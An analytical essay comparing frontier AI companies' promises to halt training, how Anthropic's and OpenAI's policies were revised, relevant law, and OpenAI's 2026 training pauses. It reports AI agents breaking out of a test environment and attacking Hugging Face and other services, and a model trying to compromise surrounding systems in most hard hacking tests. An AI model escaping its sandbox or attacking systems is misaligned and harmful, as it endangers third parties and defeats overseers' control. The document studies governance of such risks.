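A single careless competitor close behind is enough to release Anthropic from both promises. Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model in March, a careful competitor will have one in May, and a careless competitor will have one in June. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the promise it made for when it has one doesn't apply. The promise about careful competitors doesn't apply either, because the careless company can't argue convincingly that its model is safe. Anthropic may therefore carry on. If the careless company dropped out, Anthropic would have to match the careful one and delay if it fell short. If both dropped out, Anthropic would have to make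 the strong argument for safety before going on.

Anthropic doesn't define "soon". If it means a few months, the promise about a clear lead will seldom apply, because by Amodei's account the leading American companies are rarely further apart than that. When it does apply, Anthropic need not delay for longer than its lead, so its duty ends before a rival can overtake it. The promise about careful competitors could put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage, because if its safeguards were worse than everyone else's, it would have to wait while the others moved ahead.

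A model's ability to hack doesn't trigger either promise to delay. Version 3.1 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research. Both promises depend only on the automated research threshold. If a Claude model matched Astra's hacking skills but could not automate research, this policy would still allow Anthropic to continue.

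Anthropic added in April 2026 that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic said this only clarified that it is free to pause whenever it sees fit, as it had been since February. Any company has that freedom without a policy. The addition is useful mainly for answering a future executive who argues that the policy forbids an unplanned pause.

### The other five companies

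Microsoft made the plainest promise in its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025. The company said that if it identified a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, it would pause development and deployment until mitigation practices were adequate. It did not limit this promise to a list of capabilities.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, the company would not release a high-risk model. It would stop development if the risk was critical, meaning that the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate the danger.

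Google DeepMind and Amazon focused on deployment. Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case (a structured argument that risks are acceptably low) before releasing a model that has reached one of its Critical Capability Levels. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025 barred the company from deploying a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

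xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set numerical conditions for release. One required a model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The company also said it might temporarily shut down a system in an emergency, but it did not promise to stop training.

Versions later than those dated in the table may differ.

| Company and text | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | When work may resume | Exceptions |
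|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | "Further development"; at High, release | Chief executive or delegate, after advice; the board may reverse | OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards and judges the risk sufficiently low | May adjust safeguards if a rival is less careful; leadership may accept remaining risk |
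| Anthropic, April 2026 | Model can automate AI research, and Anthropic has a clear lead or all close rivals are careful | Development and deployment, "as needed" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Strong argument for safety, or protections that match careful rivals' | No duty to delay if a close rival is careless; duty also ends with the lead |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical Capability Level | Release; for AI research ability, also large-scale internal use | A corporate governance body | Approved safety case | Earlier 2025 text made adoption depend partly on other developers |
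| Meta, February 2025 | Model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Development; at high risk, release | Senior managers | Mitigations lower the risk | Harm that other tools already enable may not count |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Any risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | Executive officers or delegates | Mitigation practices catch up | None in the clause |
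| Amazon, February 2025 | Critical capability threshold | Release | Senior managers | Appropriate safeguards in place | None in the clause |
| xAI, August 2025 | Failed release test, or an emergency | Release, or the affected system | The company | Passed test, or a narrower response to the emergency | None in the clause |

Microsoft's clause is the broadest but also the hardest to hold the company to, since Microsoft alone judges what it can "sufficiently" mitigate. OpenAI described its trigger in much more detail, so when it called Astra Critical in 2026, outsiders could look up what was supposed to follow.

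### What a careless rival changes

OpenAI's exception for rivals comes into play when another frontier developer produces or releases a system with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, on these conditions:

1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
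2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does allow that, but it also applies if the rival has developed such a system without releasing it. It covers the safeguards OpenAI requires generally and does not exempt those that apply during development, so OpenAI could cite it to shorten a halt as well as to launch a product.

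The conditions offer the least protection when the rival is most reckless. A rival that releases a dangerous model with no safeguards raises the risk to everyone, so OpenAI can more easily argue that its own model adds little to that risk. OpenAI could also easily be more protective than such a company. The duty to acknowledge the change publicly is a stronger constraint, because OpenAI would have to name the risk it was accepting and defend the decision to its staff, customers and the press.

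Rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary deployment decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for such a deployment, one factor it considers is the risk already present from other companies' models. OpenAI attaches none of the three conditions to this step, so a competitor's conduct could lower the standard a little in each assessment without OpenAI announcing it.

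Anthropic handles the same problem through disclosure. Suppose it finds that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk on the world, and it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems would impose that risk anyway. It must then report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison influenced the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees Anthropic's public-benefit purpose, must also explicitly approve the risk report. OpenAI's clause on competitors names no approver beyond those in its usual procedure.

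Meta's wording worked as a competitor exception without mentioning competitors. A model can't "uniquely" enable an attack that people could already carry out with another developer's model, so each dangerous release elsewhere made Meta's threshold harder to reach. Google DeepMind was more open, writing in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

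On paper, OpenAI has the stricter rule for a close race against a careless rival. Its policy requires it to halt by default and to justify any relaxation of that requirement, while Anthropic has no default duty to halt. Whether that difference would hold in a real case depends on who makes the decision.

### Who can order a halt

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive can order a halt at any time or refuse one. The board of directors is the only body named in the framework that can overrule the chief executive, either by reversing the decision or by imposing a different one. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the advice given, but they cannot stop work.

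Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development or deployment. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards.

Outside reviewers can criticize Anthropic's risk reports but cannot order a pause. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and may publish their disagreements, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Since version 3.2, the trust can also request such a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. A scathing review could embarrass Anthropic into stopping, but the policy lets training continue while the reviewers write it.

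The power to amend a framework matters as much as the power to apply it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive decides on them under the usual procedure. An OpenAI chief executive who wanted to change the Critical clause could therefore approve a new one without a board vote, although the board could reverse the decision.

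### The Seoul promise

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit in May 2024 have fewer exceptions. All seven companies signed them, agreeing to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below those thresholds.

This commitment covers training as well as release, and it contains no exception for careless rivals. Amazon, Google DeepMind and xAI promised less in the 2025 frameworks described above, which mostly provided for delaying release. Anthropic's refusal to follow its own industry recommendations unilaterally is also hard to reconcile with the commitment. Anthropic could reply that each company chooses its own thresholds, so it may count a risk as tolerable when stopping would give the lead to someone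 more dangerous. The wording allows that reply, which is its main weakness. The commitments are voluntary, and no outside body decides whether a company has exceeded its own thresholds.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, turned some of these promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If it breaks the framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer may change the framework, but must publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. The law doesn't set a level of danger at which developers must stop training, or give any official the power to order a halt.

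It therefore matters which document a company designates as its framework under the California law. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the instruction to halt, is a separate document. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the company's approach and said it includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

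The legal document overlaps a good deal with the Preparedness Framework. Its top tier for hacking repeats the Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, but includes no order to halt development. In the legal document, OpenAI says that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient mitigations, and that a model within acceptable levels may be approved for continued development and internal use. A prosecutor could argue that a model above those levels may not be developed further, but OpenAI doesn't say so. The legal document also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

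Anthropic similarly says that it addresses the California law's definitions of catastrophic risk in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking a promise that appears only in that policy would not automatically violate the framework that the state can enforce.

The voluntary texts still matter legally, because the California law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless they are made in good faith. A company could be liable if it said it had halted under its policy while training continued, but probably not if it openly amended the policy and carried on. The penalty is also small compared with the cost of stopping, since the 20,000 idle chips in the earlier example would cost $1 million in about 17 hours.

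The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more of the development process. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not, the companies must take measures to make them acceptable before proceeding. This is close to an if-then commitment to stop training, although each company judges the risks itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI's legal document also serves as the public summary of the fuller framework that the code requires.

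Signing the code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which also binds Meta. Under the Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began to apply in August 2026. The Act does not expressly authorize the Commission to stop a training run, and it generally exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. The threat of losing European customers could still persuade a company to hold back, particularly if it had planned to sell the model there within months.

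## How the promises changed as models became more capable

Anthropic's current policy lets it keep training when a careless rival is close behind. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, announced in September 2023, was stricter. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety procedures could not keep up. The company has since revised the policy eight times. OpenAI has rewritten its framework once, and in August 2026 it announced another rewrite. Sceptics predict that such changes will loosen the duty to stop and will come just before a company would have to obey it. Readers can check this prediction against the dates and wording of the revisions.

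### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, as it later explained, safeguards were hard to specify for models several generations away.

Anthropic's duty to stop had one exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading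 the US government to regulate.

The October 2024 version also relaxed two testing rules that Anthropic had failed to meet. Anthropic had promised a full round of tests every three months, but after finishing one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months. It had also promised a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the danger threshold, but had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin. The new version replaced the figure with a more general requirement. Anthropic disclosed both lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. It argued that quarterly deadlines had left staff too little time to improve the tests, which is plausible.

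Anthropic had promised to define tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025 and activated ASL-3 safeguards in May, about when the ASL-4 tests would have been due. Anthropic said it made the change because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. The same revision added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and split the threshold for AI research in two, so the company was still planning for stronger models.

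The second change, on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security duties. ASL-3 required Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft, and the only insiders it had excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives two reasons. The weapons risk at that level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and they were more likely to defeat the safeguards than to steal the weights. Few employees could carry out such a theft.

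That may be right, but the argument didn't depend on events in 2025. Anthropic could have made it seven months earlier, when it last revised the ASL-3 standard. The approaching deadline probably prompted Anthropic to reconsider the standard. This doesn't show that Anthropic would have failed the wider standard, or that it would have released a model anyway after failing.

### The rewrite of February 2026

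On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the threshold.

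The table compares the two policies. The opening promise in the older column comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), and several other contrasts come from Williams and Freund.

| | Until February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | "Not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Plans that Anthropic will pursue alone, plus stricter industry recommendations it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally |
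| If rivals are less careful | Starts from strong safeguards and may lower them | Starts from weaker safeguards and adds to them if it has a clear lead or rivals are careful too |
| Protecting weights from state-level thieves | Anthropic's own duty at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | Model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | Model can compress two years of AI progress into one |
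| Duty at that threshold | Explain how Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Pursue published safety goals and report on them |

The old rule was close to applying in one respect. If Anthropic had concluded that a model was past the AI R&D-4 threshold, it would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic would have had to halt only if it could not make that case, and it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that addressed similar issues.

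The more demanding duties had not yet taken effect. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". By its own account, Anthropic removed the promise before it had to keep it, because it expected keeping it to become too hard.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replacements

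Anthropic mainly argued that a company that stops alone lets its least careful rivals set the pace, an argument Amodei repeated later in the year. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic also said that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. In unclear cases Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards anyway. But it had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments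 and other companies to act, and its argument was weak because it was uncertain about the risk.

Government had not filled the gap. Anthropic complained that federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety still had little influence on it. Companies also seemed unable to put some of the higher safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research organisation, ranks the security of model weights on a five-level scale. It had concluded that the top level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

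Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A strict rule could therefore have made the company's risk assessments less honest. But the new policy has the same problem wherever a delay is still possible, because the remaining promises to delay also depend on Anthropic deciding that a model is "highly capable".

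Anthropic replaced the old promise with a safety roadmap, risk reports and some outside review. The roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on and may change. The risk reports, due every three to six months, cover released models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. They must also explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. In February, however, none of Anthropic's models was capable enough to require a review, and the company was running only pilot reviews.

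Some of the roadmap goals have produced results. In February Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as everyone in its public bug bounty combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was demanding and outsiders can check the date, but Anthropic would not have had to stop anything if it had missed it.

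### The argument over the dropped promise

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options if its safeguards were not ready in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little risk even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the promise, say why, and offer more transparency. They preferred the third option. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

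They still saw a real loss, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. They did not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and then justified going ahead. They also worried that other companies would cite Anthropic when weakening their own frameworks, without publishing similar reports. But they were less alarmed than other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

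Anthropic could also have promised to halt for a short period, for example six weeks, before it was allowed to invoke the exception for careless rivals. In November it chose to delay a model for that long, although no rule required it to. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei was willing to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Such a promise would have given outsiders something to hold the company to. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding promises, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap goals or board approval before Anthropic releases a model above a certain capability.

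Other critics said Anthropic had let people believe that the old policy's promise to pause was binding when the exception made it conditional. Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct this impression. Anthropic's own documents support the charge. In the October 2024 revision that widened the exception, the company said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Staff used similar language, as in the October 2023 essay "RSPs are pauses done right" by Hubinger, who already worked at Anthropic.

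Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, conceded that its biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Anthropic also replied that it had always called the policy a living document, and the exception was already public in a footnote. This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a rule, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Anthropic benefited from a reputation for being willing to stop and explained how limited the promise was only when withdrawing it.

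### Anthropic's revisions since February

The April and May 2026 versions did not restore the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, made the most consequential later change. It redefined "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, one of the two ways a model can count as highly capable. Since April, the definition had required progress at twice the rate expected without significant AI help. Progress must now also be at least twice the fastest sustained rate observed before AI contributed significantly.

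Suppose that computing power and better algorithms used to give a ninefold gain each year, and that without AI researchers the gain would now have fallen to threefold. If AI systems keep it at ninefold, they have doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain would take two years at the threefold rate. On a natural reading of the April wording, the model responsible would have crossed the threshold. Under the July wording it would not have, because doubling the old rate would take an 81-fold gain in one year. Both of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on this definition.

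Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is not a sign of it. This is a reasonable definition of runaway progress. But the revision also makes it less likely that the company will have a duty to delay, and it came a month after the company disclosed that Claude was writing most of its code.

Other changes tightened some commitments and loosened others. To meet the threshold for novel biological weapons, a model must now substitute for scarce expert knowledge, whereas significant help was enough in the February version. But the catastrophe now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, rather than far worse. Anthropic must now disclose in general terms when it has redacted a public risk report. However, it has to show the full report to only 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it.

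Anthropic may yet add a rule about the pace of development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap schedules a policy framework on the subject for mid-January 2027. In November, Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time.

### OpenAI's two versions and the one it is writing

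OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model from Low to Critical in several kinds of risk, before and after safeguards. If a model's risk was still Critical after safeguards, OpenAI could not develop the model further.

OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite still required a halt but changed what would end it. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards had brought the risk back down to High. As worded, the 2025 rule requires OpenAI only to *specify* adequate safeguards, although it must still minimise risk during development under a separate duty. The rewrite also added an exception for when rivals are careless.

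Under the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model could reach Critical by being able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed this trigger in 2025 when it dropped persuasion from the framework, arguing that persuasion's harms did not meet the criteria for inclusion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that argument unconvincing and wrote that the need for a wider response from society did not excuse OpenAI.

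These changes loosened the rule, but their timing doesn't fit the sceptics' prediction. OpenAI made them in April 2025, almost 16 months before it first suspected that a model was Critical. It rated the models before Astra no higher than High in cybersecurity, so softening the order to halt gave it little immediate freedom.

On 18 August 2026, only 11 days after concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported OpenAI's explanation that models were now approaching or reaching thresholds it had largely written in 2023. OpenAI still used the existing definition when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and it presented the planned revision as adding safeguards throughout training.

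OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework yet. It was still working on one on 28 September, and its *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. Its statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes containment during research, monitoring of internal use and protections after release.

OpenAI's September text, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, is the best indication of what the new version might require. In it, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. If OpenAI adopts this rule, a run will need a written justification to continue, whereas today it continues unless someone finds a reason to stop it. This would be stricter than the 2025 framework, which requires a halt only at the Critical level. However, OpenAI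 calls full safety cases an aspiration and has not said who would judge them or what would count as failure.

A company also needs people to apply its rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, a few weeks before the Astra finding. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Google DeepMind

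Google DeepMind's promises have moved in the same direction. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of its framework with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, found that all three companies set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. By September 2025, Google DeepMind was promising only to hold back release and some large-scale internal use. It is unclear whether any of its models was close to triggering a halt when the company made the change, so the change is weaker evidence of motive than Anthropic's revisions are.

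### What a softer promise shows

Most of the important changes to companies' promises to stop have loosened them, as the sceptics predicted. The sceptics' prediction about timing fits Anthropic's 2025 changes well and its 2026 rewrite partly, but it does not fit OpenAI's 2025 rewrite. It is harder to tell whether a company that softens a promise to stop is unwilling to stop.

A softened promise is only weak evidence that a developer would refuse to pause if developers willing to pause often soften their promises too. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks it 60% likely that a developer would refuse a costly pause. Developers who would refuse soften their promises 90% of the time as models improve, while those who would pause do so 50% of the time because their first drafts were poor. Seeing the developer soften its promise should then raise the observer's estimate from 60% to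 about 73%.

A company may drop a promise because it would otherwise break it, because the promise was badly written, or because it wants to promise only what it will do. The timing of the change is weak evidence of which reason applies. When a model is about to cross a threshold, a company unwilling to keep its promise will be tempted to change the rule, but people will also notice bad drafting that they missed while the threshold was far off.

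The replacement is more informative, because a company that is only correcting a bad draft should write a clearer rule that demands about as much. If a threshold is hard to measure, for instance, the company could promise to act whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed it. Anthropic had already done this in practice with its biological safeguards, and OpenAI did it with Astra. In version 3.0, however, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in the case it considered most likely, a close race with careless rivals, instead of tying the promise to a better trigger. The ambiguity of the old thresholds can explain why Anthropic redrew them, but only the argument about competition explains why it withdrew the promise in that case.

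That leaves the other two explanations, and the difference between them matters less than it seems for predicting a halt. If a company promises only what it will do, withdrawing a promise to pause means it does not expect to pause in those circumstances. It deserves credit for honesty, and its remaining promises become more believable, but it is unlikely to halt for long while a careless rival is close. Anthropic's rewrite is good evidence of this because the company stated its view openly, so nobody has to infer it from the timing.

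A company's conduct can still show whether it treats its weaker promises as a minimum or as the most it will do. In November, Anthropic held back its next model for six weeks, though no incident or rule forced it to. It would have had little reason to do so if it had dropped the pledge simply to be free of restraint. The delay suggests that its leaders will make some sacrifice to slow down, but it doesn't contradict what the February rewrite implied about longer stops.

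OpenAI's case is still undecided. Its next framework will be its first since a model reached Critical, so the company will write it knowing fairly well what it would lose by halting. If OpenAI keeps the order to halt and requires safeguards to pass a test before work resumes, the 2025 wording will look like a drafting error that the company has corrected. If it replaces the order with only monitoring and documentation, the sceptics will have a much clearer example than the 2025 rewrite gave them.

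## OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never stopped any of its AI development over safety concerns before the summer of 2026. It then did so twice in about ten weeks. The first pause consisted of several overlapping stops that ended on different dates. The second covered more kinds of work but ended sooner.

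### The first halt

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. The company immediately suspended the research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, but some jobs needed changes before they could restart. Also in July, OpenAI suspended internal access to a long-running research model. That limited how staff could use the model but did not by itself rule out further training.

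The two-week pause in RL also followed the attack. It affected the newest models OpenAI planned to release and included some of Astra's training. Engineers used the time to isolate the research systems more strictly, test them for weaknesses and monitor more of what the models did. OpenAI did not list pretraining among the work it had paused.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, having concluded this the night before. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and continued the rest, still intending to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause possibly the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model because of its hacking skills.

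OpenAI disclosed the RL stop on 18 August, days after Anthropic said its own most capable models would not need a pause. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold. Many jobs involving Astra or hacking research were also on hold until engineers moved them to more secure systems. The company gave safety and alignment research priority in the move.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. It disclosed this on 1 September, in the post that confirmed Astra's Critical rating, and added that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first warning that the model might be Critical. It had already said it would restrict access to the model's strongest hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

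### Length and cost

OpenAI gave a length for only one of these stops, the two-week pause in RL. The delay to the largest run lasted at least ten days, from the announcement on 18 August to the restart, or more than five weeks if OpenAI had held the run back since disclosing the attack in the week of 20 July. Outsiders cannot tell whether training had begun before the hold, because OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" a run it had previously paused.

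OpenAI has not said how much the halt cost. Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, as Forlini reports. That estimate excludes the cost of delaying training, which may have been much higher.

The new monitoring could set OpenAI's work back more than the two-week stop did. With a fixed number of chips, an overhead of 20% would take one-sixth of the capacity for monitoring, which over a year equals two months of the monitored work. The loss to OpenAI's research as a whole would be smaller, because the estimate covers only the computing power used to run models, not the power used to adjust their weights. OpenAI also monitored its riskiest work before July, so part of the overhead is not new. Still, a company that permanently accepts such an overhead may give up more than one that stops for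 two weeks and then returns to its old methods.

Outsiders could check little of this because the dates and the scope came from OpenAI's own posts and briefings. OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July attack when it announced its new safeguards, and Forlini wrote that without those details it was difficult to say whether the safeguards were adequate.

### What OpenAI showed before restarting

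On 18 August OpenAI said it wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the largest run. When it announced the restart, the reason it gave was that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not name any result that the models had to achieve before the restart.

The same post did contain test results for Astra, which are relevant because OpenAI had been holding back larger runs for future versions of that model. In one test set, OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would try to compromise the surrounding systems instead. Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to in 56% of the tests when it ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while Astra never did. In another set, testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests,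 and Sol refused 59%.

The first result directly concerns the behaviour that had alarmed OpenAI in July. But the company designed the test around an incident it already understood, and it had trained Astra to respect restrictions of this kind, so the model could do well on the test and still misbehave in an unfamiliar setting. A score of zero is also weak evidence unless the number of tests is large, since 100 clean results would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The refusal figures mainly concern misuse by customers. They justify more confidence in releasing Astra, but provide little evidence about whether training its successor was safe.

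### Did the Critical rule cause the halt?

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August, the Hugging Face attack and the finding about Astra, and they support different predictions about when it would stop again. If the Critical rule caused the halt, OpenAI kept a written promise and should stop again when another model crosses a threshold. If the attack caused it, OpenAI may not stop again until something else goes badly wrong.

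OpenAI played down the attack, telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made them more urgent. On 7 August Axios reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI acted when it only suspected that Astra was Critical, 25 days before it confirmed this, though it could have used the lack of confirmation as an excuse to wait.

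However, the dates suggest that the attack prompted the RL stop. On 18 August OpenAI described the two-week stop in the past tense, and smaller-scale training was already under way. The stop must therefore have begun by about 4 August, before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. The Associated Press dates the first halt to July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In September, OpenAI also said that the two-week stop followed the attack and was meant to harden its training systems.

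So the attack probably caused the RL stop, while the Critical rule caused the restrictions on Astra that OpenAI announced on 7 August. Both may have helped delay the largest run.

Even for Astra, OpenAI read the rule narrowly, letting development continue on any job that already met the new security rules. If those rules count as the safeguards that the framework requires OpenAI to specify, the halt ended immediately for those jobs. The largest run restarted four days before OpenAI publicly confirmed the Critical rating, and OpenAI did not order another stop after confirming it.

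Some outsiders thought the rule should have applied earlier, to a different model. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, spoke to three of them about two weeks before the Astra finding. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the unreleased model involved in the July attack appeared to meet the Critical definition. He asked whether OpenAI would have Critical safeguards in place before continuing. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed that the model met the definition on a plain reading. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

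Johnson also pointed out that OpenAI could disagree, because one part of the definition refers to flaws of every severity and the attack may not have involved the most serious ones. But the other part, on new kinds of attack, does not depend on severity, so OpenAI would also have had to argue that the attack was not new or that the target was not well defended. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and instead referred to a review it was conducting with outside advisers.

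On 1 September OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not given that rating to the different model involved in the July attack. Laboratory tests of Astra were enough to trigger the rule, even though the other model's attack on a real company had not been. OpenAI may have had good technical reasons for treating the two models differently.

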